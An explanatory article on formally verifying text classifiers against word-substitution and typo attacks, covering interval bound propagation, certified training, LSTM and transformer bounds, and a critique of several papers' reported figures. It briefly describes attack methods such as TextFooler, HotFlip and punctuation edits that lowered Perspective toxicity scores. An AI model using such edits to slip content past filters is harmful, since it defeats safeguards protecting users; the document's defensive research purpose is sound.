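# Formal verification of text classifiers: limits of scale and of linguistic realism

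## What would it mean to prove that a text classifier is robust?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed number of classes. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that mark film reviews as positive or negative. The accurate ones today are mostly neural networks, which sometimes change their answer when someone replaces a word with a near-synonym. Formal verification tries to rule out such changes by mathematical proof. A program called a verifier takes the network and a precisely defined set of altered inputs, and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer on all of them.

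Replacing one word with a synonym can change a classifier's prediction. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews. Replacing "found" with "discovered" in the phrase "I've finally found a movie worse than" changed the classifier's label for one review from negative to positive.

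Misclassifying a film review does little harm, but Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe a case where errors could matter more. Proposed laws would require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine when a user asks, and users can ask in almost endless ways ("Am I speaking with a person?", "Aren't you a chatbot?"). A classifier that recognises most of these phrasings would still leave the operator at risk of breaking the law when it misses one.

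### From words to an answer

The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then uses a table to replace each token with an embedding, a vector that represents it. Everything after this step is arithmetic on these vectors. Jia and colleagues started from vectors of 300 numbers. Their simplest classifier averages the embeddings of all the words in a review and feeds the average to a small neural network. Larger models combine the embeddings in more complex ways, so the vector for "bank" can depend on whether "river" is next to it.

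The last layer produces one score per class. Many classifiers pass the scores s₁, …, sₙ through the softmax function, which turns the i-th score into a probability, exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)). *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines the classifier's answer as the class with the largest output. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so a verifier can skip it and compare the scores directly.

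### The property to prove

Write x for the original text, y for the class that the classifier assigns to it, and f_c(x) for the score of class c. Write S(x) for the perturbation set, the set of altered inputs over which the classifier must keep its answer. The classifier is robust at x when

f_y(x′) > f_c(x′) for every x′ in S(x) and every class c other than y.

Equivalently, the property holds if y's margin over the highest-scoring other label is above zero even at the x′ in S(x) where that margin is smallest.

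The property concerns one input at a time, so a proof for one review does not cover the next. Researchers therefore run the verifier over a whole test set and report the share of inputs for which it succeeds. The formula also does not require y to be the correct class, so a classifier that labels every input "positive" counts as robust on all of them.

Everything then hangs on S(x), and the literature uses three main kinds.

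The first uses substitution lists. Each position in the sentence has a list of allowed words, including the original word, and S(x) contains every sentence formed by choosing one word from each list. Jia and colleagues took up to eight neighbours of each word from a vector space built to keep antonyms far apart, and used a language model to discard substitutions that made the text too improbable. All sentences in S(x) have the same number of words, and the word order never changes.

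An ε-ball contains every vector within distance ε of a given embedding. This set is a natural choice in image recognition, where a slightly altered vector is a slightly altered picture. In text, most vectors in the ball don't correspond to any sentence, a mismatch that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap.

The remaining kind limits the number of edits, so S(x) contains every text that can be made from x with at most k insertions, deletions, swaps or replacements of characters or words. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that edits as crude as adding full stops and spaces were enough to lower the toxicity scores from Google's Perspective service. The sets grow quickly with k. A string of 100 letters has 2,500 variants with exactly one letter replaced and about 3.1 million with exactly two.

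None of these contains the others. Replacing "found" with "discovered" takes one swap from a substitution list but many character edits, while a typing error is not on any list of synonyms.

### Why testing cannot settle it

With substitution lists, S(x) is finite, so in principle a tester could run the classifier on every sentence in it. A 20-word sentence with six choices at each position has 6²⁰ variants, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 116 years. The IMDB reviews are longer, and Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10³¹ variants per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

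Spot checks take little compute, but they can easily miss harmful rewordings. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) estimated how often a random rewording leaves a well-trained model's answer unchanged, and found a probability above 0.9 in 90.66% of the perturbation sets it examined. There were still harmful rewordings close to almost every input, but they made up a very small share of the set. If one variant in a billion flips the answer, the 20-word sentence has about 3.7 million harmful variants, and a million random tests will still miss every one of them 999 times out of 1,000.

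An attack program does better because it searches for counterexamples. TextFooler, one of the attacks surveyed by Goyal and colleagues, finds the words that most affect the classifier's output and greedily replaces them with synonyms until the label changes. One counterexample is enough to refute robustness, but if the search fails, a counterexample may still exist.

### What a verifier's answer is worth

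A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with either a proof or a counterexample. A verifier can have either property without the other. For example, one that returns "unknown" to every query is sound but incomplete, and it has no practical use.

Researchers working on text usually use incomplete verifiers. Casadio and colleagues describe their paper as the first to use a complete verifier based on satisfiability solving, called Marabou, for language tasks.

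Independently of this distinction, a guarantee can be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic guarantee is a proof that holds with certainty for every input in the perturbation set. A probabilistic guarantee rests on random samples and may be wrong with a small stated probability, typically 0.01% according to Casadio and colleagues, who for that reason do not count such verifiers as sound. This figure is the probability that an unlucky draw of samples leads the verifier to issue a false certificate, not the share of rewordings on which the classifier may fail.

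### Why exact answers cost so much

People accept verifiers that can answer "unknown" because an exact answer can take too long to compute. Many networks get their flexibility from the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. If we fix which ReLUs are active and which output zero, the whole network becomes linear, and standard linear programming answers the query fast. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ such patterns, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes how a solver that treats each ReLU as an either-or choice may try them all.

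This difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than from a poor algorithm. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints leads a ReLU network to an output that satisfies others. Every search problem whose solutions can be checked quickly reduces to any NP-complete problem, and no known method solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

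The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. (For "not C", feed in 1 − C.) Add up the outputs of all n clauses, and the total reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. So a fast way to tell whether the network's output can reach n would be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

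The same construction works for substitution lists with almost no changes. If each position offers two words, one with embedding 0 and the other with embedding 1, and the classifier changes its answer only when the total reaches n, then any rewording that changes the answer is a solution to the puzzle.

When the inputs range over a continuous interval, the network needs an extra part that forces them to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the part used in the original proof let through every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The theorem still holds with this correction, and they extended it to networks with just one layer and one output. They also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs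 is bounded, so the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs.

The discussion so far concerns finding a counterexample. Certifying robustness requires proving that none exists, which is coNP-complete, as Bollig explains. Choosing a smaller or simpler input region does not avoid this difficulty. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved coNP-hardness for two-layer networks with a single output, on any input region that contains an open set (roughly, a solid chunk of the space, however small).

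These are worst-case results, and trained networks are not built to encode logic problems. The Reluplex algorithm, which delays choosing between the two states of a ReLU for as long as it can, proved several properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Three hundred ReLUs allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns of states, so the algorithm must have succeeded without checking most of them. Modern language models are far larger, however, and they also contain exponentials and products of variables, which this kind of case-splitting does not cover. Bollig writes that verification of transformers, the design behind most language models, has "only been addressed sparingly so far".

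Practical verifiers therefore over-approximate the range of margins that the sentences in S(x) produce. They use a larger range that is quick to compute and certain to contain the true one. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network layer by layer.

Suppose the true margins for some sentence run from 0.3 to 2.1. A verifier that computes a range of 0.1 to 2.6 has a proof, because every value in that range is positive. A looser verifier might compute −0.4 to 3.0 for the same classifier and sentence. It then has to return "unknown", because the negative values could come from a real rewording or from the looseness of its own bounds.

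### Two numbers with the truth in between

Ideally, we would measure a classifier's robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs for which it classifies every member of the input's perturbation set correctly. Nobody can compute this directly for large sets, but two measurable numbers bound it from above and below.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and the verifier proves robust. If the verifier is sound, this is a lower bound on the share that are both correctly classified and robust, since some robust inputs may lack a proof. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after a particular search for harmful changes. Each successful attack shows that an input is vulnerable, but the search may miss other vulnerable inputs, so this number is an upper bound on the same share.

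Jia and colleagues report both for 1,000 IMDB reviews. The attack was a genetic algorithm that mixed and mutated a population of 60 altered reviews over 40 rounds. The classifier in each row is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the sequence of embeddings.

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With random substitutions added to the data | 0.3% | 35.2% |
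| Certified training (minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss) | 74.2% | 75.0% |

In the last row, the true robust accuracy lies within a range of less than one percentage point. In the middle row, it lies somewhere between 0.3% and 35.2%, which is too wide a range to be very informative. A stronger attack might lower the upper figure, or a tighter verifier might raise the lower one, but we cannot tell which from the numbers alone. A low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is fragile, because it may only mean that the verifier and the classifier are poorly matched.

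### What a percentage leaves out

A certified accuracy of 74.2% means little unless the reader knows how strong the guarantee is, which models the method can handle, and which rewordings the perturbation set covers. The figure from Jia and colleagues is a deterministic guarantee for a small network against word swaps from short lists. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) also covers word swaps, but it certifies BERT, a much larger pretrained language model, and its guarantee is probabilistic. It uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and derives a guarantee from the vote. The two papers' percentages measure different things and should not be compared directly.

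The choice of rewordings, the easiest of the three to overlook, directly affects the score. The property has to hold for every member of S(x), so adding sentences to the set can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. If S(x) contains only x, every correct answer counts as robust, and robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

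## How are synonym swaps certified in small classifiers?

Researchers first used interval bound propagation (IBP) to certify image classifiers, and two groups adapted it to text in 2019. Jia and colleagues let an attacker swap every word of a text at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allowed only a few swaps or typing errors per text. Both groups used small networks and found that IBP proves little about a network that wasn't trained to be verified this way.

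### From a word list to a class score

Suppose a word has two allowed substitutes and embeddings contain two numbers instead of 300. The original word sits at (1, 2) and the substitutes at (2, 1) and (2, 3). IBP encloses these points in the smallest box whose sides are parallel to the axes. To find it, the verifier takes the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among the three points, which gives 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3.

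The box also contains points, such as (1, 3), that belong to no word on the list. As with any over-approximation, these extra points can make a proof fail, but a proof that succeeds is still valid.

A longer text has one box per word, so a 200-word review with embeddings of 300 numbers has 60,000 intervals, whether the substitution lists allow a thousand sentences or 10³¹.

Most of a network's arithmetic happens in affine layers, which compute y = Wx + b for a matrix of weights W and a vector b. To make an output as small as possible, combine the positive weights with the lower limits of the inputs and the negative weights with the upper limits. Write W⁺ for W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for W with its positive entries set to zero. If the inputs lie between l and u, the outputs lie between

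l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

In a layer with two neurons, 2x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, the computed limits of the first are 2·1 − 3 = −1 and 2·2 − 1 = 3, and those of the second are 2 and 5. Over the three actual words, the first neuron only ranges from 0 to 3. The −1 comes from the corner (1, 3), which matches none of the words.

The verifier then applies the ReLU to each limit separately, which works because max(0, z) never decreases as z grows. The first interval becomes [0, 3] and the second stays at [2, 5].

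Now let the score for "positive" be the sum of the two neurons' values, and the score for "negative" be half the first neuron's value. IBP places the positive score in [2, 8] and the negative score in [0, 1.5]. The positive score's lower bound, 2, is above the negative score's upper bound, 1.5, so the classifier is provably robust to these swaps.

The calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds, while their genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews.

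### Why the bounds loosen with depth

After one affine layer, each neuron's limits are exact for the box, since some corner of the box attains them. The trouble starts when a later layer combines neurons that depend on the same inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and let

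y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂.

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives z = 2x₁, so the true range of z is [−2, 2]. IBP works through the layers in order. It correctly computes a range of [−2, 2] for both y₁ and y₂, then adds their limits to get [−4, 4] for z, which is twice as wide as the true range.

For z to reach 4, y₁ and y₂ would both have to equal 2, but y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. An interval holds only a neuron's two extreme values, not the inputs that produce them, so IBP cannot detect the conflict.

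The error compounds across layers. Suppose a network repeatedly applies the same layer (one sum, one difference). Two applications turn (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 2x₂), so the true ranges double with every second layer, while the IBP ranges double with every layer. After ten layers, the true range of each output is [−32, 32] and the IBP range is [−1024, 1024]. In general, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the width of the IBP ranges grows like ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ is the spectral radius of W with its minus signs removed. This is roughly the factor by which repeated multiplication by that matrix stretches a vector. In the example, ρ is 2.

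The same paper reports measurements on networks that read handwritten digits, where the arithmetic is the same as for text classifiers. The baseline was CROWN, a linear relaxation method that encloses each nonlinear operation between linear functions. CROWN carries linear expressions in the original inputs through the network, which preserves the relation z = 2x₁. Replacing it with IBP for some of the intermediate bounds shifted the final lower bounds by up to 5.64 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and expected their bounds to loosen in deeper ones.

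### Training a network that IBP can certify

Ordinary training does nothing to keep the intervals narrow. Even for the simple averaging classifier of Jia and colleagues, IBP could certify only 0.8% of IMDB reviews after such training.

Giving all synonyms the same embedding ensures that a swap changes nothing, but it also merges words with opposite meanings, because each word is grouped with its synonyms, their synonyms, and so on. When Jia and colleagues merged all words connected in this way, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

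Certified training changes the network instead. For each training text, the program runs IBP and builds an imaginary worst case, in which the correct class gets its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. The loss on these scores is at least as large as the loss on any sentence in the perturbation set. Training then minimises

(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (worst-case loss),

where κ sets the balance between the two. The bounds consist of the same kinds of operations as the network, so standard gradient methods can minimise them. Jia and colleagues used κ = 0.8 on IMDB.

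The full boxes are too hard to learn from at the start, so the program shrinks each box to the embedding of the original word and gradually expands it during training. Starting with full boxes lowered the averaging classifier's certified accuracy on development data from 68.8% to 46.6%.

Part of the benefit comes from adjusting the embeddings. Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer that transforms each word's vector before IBP computes the box, so training can arrange substitutes to fit closely within a box. Without this layer, or with the boxes computed before it, their convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on development data.

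Training can also reduce the kind of cancellation in later layers that loosened the IBP limits in the worked example. If every weight after the first box is positive, a ReLU network's outputs all rise with its inputs, and the IBP limits are exact for that box. Not every weight has to be positive, but the worst-case loss penalises weights whose effects cancel, even when the cancellation helps classification.

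Jia and colleagues tested the method on IMDB and on SNLI, where the task is to determine whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, the attacker may change only the second sentence. The table adds to the figures already given for the convolutional network, whose 74.2% is still the paper's best IMDB result.

| Task and classifier | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, certified training | Under attack, certified training |
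|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged embeddings | 0.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| SNLI, summed embeddings | 2.3% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| SNLI, attention between the two sentences | 1.4% | 72.4% | 73.7% |

Training for certification lowers accuracy on unaltered text, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the summed embeddings on SNLI. Overfitting does not explain the drop on IMDB, because the network trained this way reached only 86% on its own training reviews, below the ordinary network's 89% on unseen ones. Making the network deeper or wider did not help, and Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might. Each training epoch also took two to four times as long.

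Of the successful attacks on the ordinary network, 92% hit reviews that it had classified correctly with more than 70% confidence, compared with 14% after certified training. Attacks on the certified network usually either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed, whereas many attacks on the ordinary network succeeded only after changing more words.

Certified training also encourages classifiers to rely on words that have no substitutes, which raises certified accuracy because an attacker cannot change those words. Jia and colleagues anticipated this and deleted every word outside the vocabulary from which they built their substitution lists. But 24,389 words within that vocabulary have no neighbours to swap in, and nothing in the training objective discourages a network from relying on them.

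### When the attacker has a budget

A box around every word allows for all words being swapped at once. This suits the perturbation set of Jia and colleagues, but it gives looser bounds than necessary if the attacker can change at most δ words or characters, as in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. Suppose a neuron sums contributions from 20 words, and swapping any one word changes the sum by at most 0.1. The boxes allow a change of up to 2.0, but an attacker limited to three swaps can change the sum by at most 0.3.

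Huang and colleagues replaced the input box with a simplex, the set of all weighted averages of a list of corner points. Write x₀ for the vector of the original text (all its embeddings placed end to end) and p for the vector of a text with a single substitution. One corner is x₀, and each possible substitution contributes the corner

x₀ + δ(p − x₀),

which exaggerates the effect of that substitution δ times.

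The exaggeration brings the combined edits inside. With δ = 3, a text with three substitutions at different positions equals x₀ plus three differences of the form p − x₀, which is the average of the three matching corners. A text with fewer substitutions is also an average of three points, with x₀ in place of each missing corner.

An affine function on a simplex reaches its minimum and maximum at the corners. The verifier therefore passes each corner through the first layer, records each neuron's smallest and largest values, and continues with ordinary IBP. In the 20-word example, the simplex gives the correct limit of 0.3 for three swaps.

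The simplex's advantage shrinks as the budget grows. With a budget of 20 swaps, the simplex multiplies the effect of the most influential word by 20, while the boxes add up the words' individual effects, so the boxes are at least as tight at that neuron. Neither shape is better in general, and the choice should depend on the perturbation set.

The budgets also kept the perturbation sets small enough for Huang and colleagues to run the classifier on every member, which took up to 1,436,026 runs for one sentence. This gave them the exact robust accuracy, which is normally infeasible to compute.

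The experiments used small convolutional networks on SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, and AG News, a dataset of news items labelled by topic. The attacker could make up to three changes on SST and two on AG News. Each change was either a synonym swap or a typing error that replaced a character with its neighbour on the keyboard. In the table, "adversarial" training means adding examples found by HotFlip to the training data. HotFlip is the attack program that also produced the attack figures.

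| Dataset and edits | Training | Unaltered text | Under HotFlip | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typing errors | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | Certified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, typing errors | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
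| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | Certified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The second row shows that accuracy under attack can overstate robustness. On SST typing errors, adversarial training scores slightly higher than certified training against HotFlip (74.9% versus 73.1%), but its accuracy falls to 25.8% under the exhaustive check. The network had learned to resist the attack it trained on, but many other typing errors still changed its answer, including "sern" for "seen", which HotFlip missed.

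Certified training helps much less with synonym swaps. It beat adversarial training by only 1.9 percentage points and lost 3.3 points on unaltered text. No SST sentence had more than 5,136 variants, and certified training is most useful when the perturbation set is too large for an attack to cover.

The exact figures come from enumeration, so they do not measure how much IBP can prove. For SST typing errors, Huang and colleagues report that IBP certified about as many inputs as the exhaustive check if the network had undergone certified training. For other networks the bounds were very loose. Embeddings that place synonyms closer together helped even there, raising the share IBP could verify by up to 33.2%.

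### Networks that read one word at a time

An LSTM is a network that reads a text in order and keeps a running memory. At word t it updates its memory c and its output h by

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ and hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ),

where the multiplications apply entry by entry. The gates f, i and o take values between 0 and 1 and control how much the network keeps, adds and passes on. It computes the gates and the candidate memory g from the current word and the previous output.

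Here IBP needs a rule for multiplying two uncertain numbers. Jia and colleagues multiply their lower and upper limits in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest results. This treats the numbers as independent, although both depend on the same words, so every multiplication can loosen the resulting limits. The chain of calculations is also long, since the first word of a 200-word review affects the answer through 200 successive updates.

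Even so, the LSTM in the IMDB table reached 63.0% certified accuracy. The attack reduced its accuracy only to 64.7%, so the bounds were fairly tight after certified training. The LSTM trails the convolutional network because it is itself less accurate on altered reviews. Loose bounds probably reduce accuracy during training, when they push the network towards functions that are easy to bound.

Jia and colleagues built an artificial task to test whether a certified LSTM can still retain information over many steps. The network had to determine whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, but these had at most about ten words, and training succeeded only after 50 epochs without the worst-case loss.

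In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) introduced ARC, which builds the perturbation set from user-defined string transformations instead of fixed lists. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, write that ARC encloses the results in a box, propagates it with IBP, and works well only up to two word substitutions. Their assessment deserves some caution because they propose a competing method, but a box that loosens as edits increase would fit the pattern above.

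### Bounding how fast the output can change

The competing method bounds derivatives instead of values. Bouri and Saoud define a Growth Bound Matrix M for a function F. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the absolute derivative of output i with respect to input j, anywhere in the input region. By the mean value theorem, changing the input by a vector d then changes output i by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |dⱼ|.

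If these limits, carried through to the class scores, are smaller than the classifier's margin for every allowed substitution, they prove robustness.

In the worked example, z = 2x₁ has derivative 2 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂. Starting from (0, 0), the formula gives the exact range [−2, 2]. The range is exact only because we differentiated the whole function. If we bound each layer separately and multiply the matrices, we lose all the signs and get [−4, 4], as with IBP.

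Bouri and Saoud derive a matrix M for a convolutional layer, one step of an LSTM and one step of S4, a model whose memory follows a linear update. During training they add the sum of all entries of M to the loss, so that the network learns to react less to small changes. For their LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, they compute M only for the last step in each direction. This helps to make training fast, at 25 seconds per epoch against almost five minutes for IBP. However, M then does not directly bound the effect of a swap earlier in the text, because that effect passes through many steps before it reaches the last one. Covering such a swap would require multiplying the bounds for all those steps, which would make the overall bound loose again.

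Their introduction reports 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points above IBP. That number matches the bidirectional LSTM's accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches for harmful combinations of substitutions. The IBP-trained LSTM scored 67.6% under the same attack. The paper defines only two metrics, accuracy on unaltered text and accuracy under attack. The 84.3% is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the true value could be much lower. For a different network, accuracy was 74.9% under the HotFlip attack, but the exact robust accuracy was 25.8%.

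The method defends well against known attacks. The LSTM kept 89.6% accuracy on unaltered reviews, compared with 77.6% after IBP training, and scored between 76.8% and 84.3% under three attacks. With the new penalty, S4's accuracy under attack was between 42.6% and 52.6%. The paper also reports 90.6% accuracy under the TextFooler attack for classifiers built on BERT, but these use BERT as a frozen embedding layer. The matrices cover only the layers above BERT, so they don't limit how far a synonym can move BERT's output.

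Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a bound on curvature, meaning how quickly the derivatives themselves change. A three-dimensional table of numbers T bounds the second derivatives of an LSTM step or a convolutional layer, and training penalises the entries of both M and T. According to their theorem, output i changes by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |dⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |dⱼ| |dₖ|.

Adding the second sum does not improve the certificate. M already bounds the derivatives over the whole input region, so the first sum is a valid limit by itself. The second sum is never negative, so adding it can only make the limit looser. A second-order term would help if the first sum used the exact derivatives at the original text. As the theorem stands, any benefit must come from training, for instance because the penalty on T makes the network smoother.

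The paper claims 90.7% certified robust accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, and a gain of 23.4 points over the Growth Bound Matrix. Again, the figure is accuracy under the PSO attack. A second problem is that Bouri and colleagues attack only texts that the network already classified correctly, which is how a network with 63.3% ordinary accuracy can score 90.7%. Their figures for the older methods are identical to those of Bouri and Saoud, who describe their test texts only as a random sample.

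The older figures appear to count every sampled text, which would make them not comparable with the new ones. In the row for IBP, a convolutional network scores 81.7% on unaltered IMDB reviews and 76.0% under the genetic attack, close to the 81% and 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured by counting every review. For the PSO attack, the table puts both sets of figures on a rough common scale by multiplying the new accuracy under attack by the accuracy on unaltered text.

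| Dataset and network | Growth Bound Matrix | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, share of all texts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

On this scale the newer method does worse in all four rows, and the same is true for the other two attacks in the paper. Much of the loss comes from its lower accuracy on unaltered text, which is 63.3% for the convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, compared with 72.8% for the Growth Bound Matrix. The estimate is crude because its two factors come from different samples, but a fair count is unlikely to show a gain of 23 points. Neither paper reports how many inputs its bounds certify, so neither has a figure comparable to the 63.0% that Jia and colleagues proved for their LSTM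 in 2019.

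## Why is self-attention hard to bound?

The convolutional networks of the previous section multiply each word's vector by fixed weights. Transformers such as BERT also multiply the vectors of different words together, so if an attacker can swap both words, both factors are uncertain. The LSTM also multiplies pairs of uncertain numbers, but in a transformer these products determine how much each word influences every other word, and each layer adds many thousands of them.

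### What one attention head computes

A transformer keeps one vector per token and updates all of them in every layer. Self-attention is the step that moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads, which run in parallel and have separate weights. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the vectors that enter a head. The head multiplies each zᵢ by three fixed matrices, which gives a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then computes

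sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)),

yᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ,

where d is the number of entries in a query. The score sᵢⱼ is large when the query at position i matches the key at position j. Softmax turns the scores at position i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output yᵢ is the average of the values under these weights. When a head updates the vector for "bank", it can give most of the weight to "river".

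A verifier has to bound the products of queries and keys, the softmax, and the products of attention weights and values. It also has to bound layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the words, so the verifier has to divide by an uncertain number. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers. It turns every division x/y into a product by first bounding 1/y, which has only one input.

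Most of the work therefore involves products. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 144 heads, and each of its queries has 64 entries. If 20 tokens all attend to one another, a head of this size computes 20 × 20 × 64 = 25,600 products for its scores and another 25,600 for its outputs.

### A product has no linear pieces

A verifier can treat a ReLU exactly by splitting it into its two linear cases, but the product qk is curved everywhere. Its graph is a saddle, curving upwards along k = q, where it equals q², and downwards along k = −q, where it equals −q². It is linear only if one factor is fixed. Splitting the ranges of q and k into smaller intervals reduces the error but never removes it, and the number of cases grows fast. Halving the range of every entry in one query and one key in GPT-2 small would create 2¹²⁸ cases for a single score.

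A linear relaxation instead encloses the saddle between planes. Suppose the verifier already knows that q lies between l_q and u_q, and k between l_k and u_k. Then q − l_q and u_k − k are both at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying out (q − l_q)(u_k − k) ≥ 0 gives an upper plane:

qk ≤ u_k · q + l_q · k − l_q · u_k.

Starting from (u_q − q)(k − l_k) ≥ 0 gives another:

qk ≤ l_k · q + u_q · k − u_q · l_k.

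Two lower planes follow in the same way.

If q and k both range over [−1, 1], the upper planes are q − k + 1 and −q + k + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the true product is −1, but the first plane gives 3 and the second gives −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the two planes' values swap. Each plane touches the saddle along two adjacent edges of the square and is far above it at the corner opposite where those edges meet.

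The first plane's error is (q − l_q)(u_k − k), the same expression used to derive the plane. Its maximum is the width of q's interval times the width of k's, which is 2 × 2 = 4 in the example.

### What a better choice of plane can repair

Shi and colleagues always use the first plane. Taking the lower of the two at every point would be tighter, but the result has a crease and is no longer a plane. Carrying both planes forward from every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, get around this by writing the lower of the two as

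first − ReLU(first − second).

The curved operation is now a ReLU, and verifiers have long enclosed ReLUs between straight lines. Replacing it with a line of slope α, where α lies between 0 and 1, gives the blend

(1 − α) · first + α · second,

which is a plane again and still a valid upper bound. An optimiser can then tune α separately for each product, in the way that training tunes weights.

For example, let q range over [−1, 1] and suppose that the same word determines both factors, so that k = −q. The product is then −q², which never exceeds 0. The first plane becomes 2q + 1 and the second becomes −2q + 1, and each reaches 3. Blending them equally gives 1 for every q, which lowers the upper bound from 3 to 1.

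The verifier cannot lower the upper bound below 1. The product equals 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so every plane above the saddle must be at least 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), where the true product is 0. Keeping both planes would not lower the bound there. To get below 1, the verifier would have to use the fact that k = −q, which rules out those two corners, but it discarded this fact when it described q and k by separate intervals.

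Liu and colleagues also propose a version that needs less computation, which picks one of the two planes by comparing how far the difference between them extends above and below zero. In their printed formulas, however, both distances equal the product of the two interval widths, so the rule always ties. Averaged over the rectangle, the two planes are equally far above the saddle, and a sensible choice has to depend on what the network later does with the product. Any benefit of the rule must come from details of the program, such as tighter ranges for the difference or the way it breaks ties.

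In their experiments, an attacker moves the embedding of one word, and the verifier searches for the largest distance within which it can prove that the classifier's answer stays the same. For models with one layer, neither version improved much on the planes of Shi and colleagues. For models with six layers, the rule certified distances 1.8 times as large in the best case, and the optimiser 3.6 times. The standard models tested leave out the division in layer normalisation, which is one of the four operations that a verifier would otherwise have to bound.

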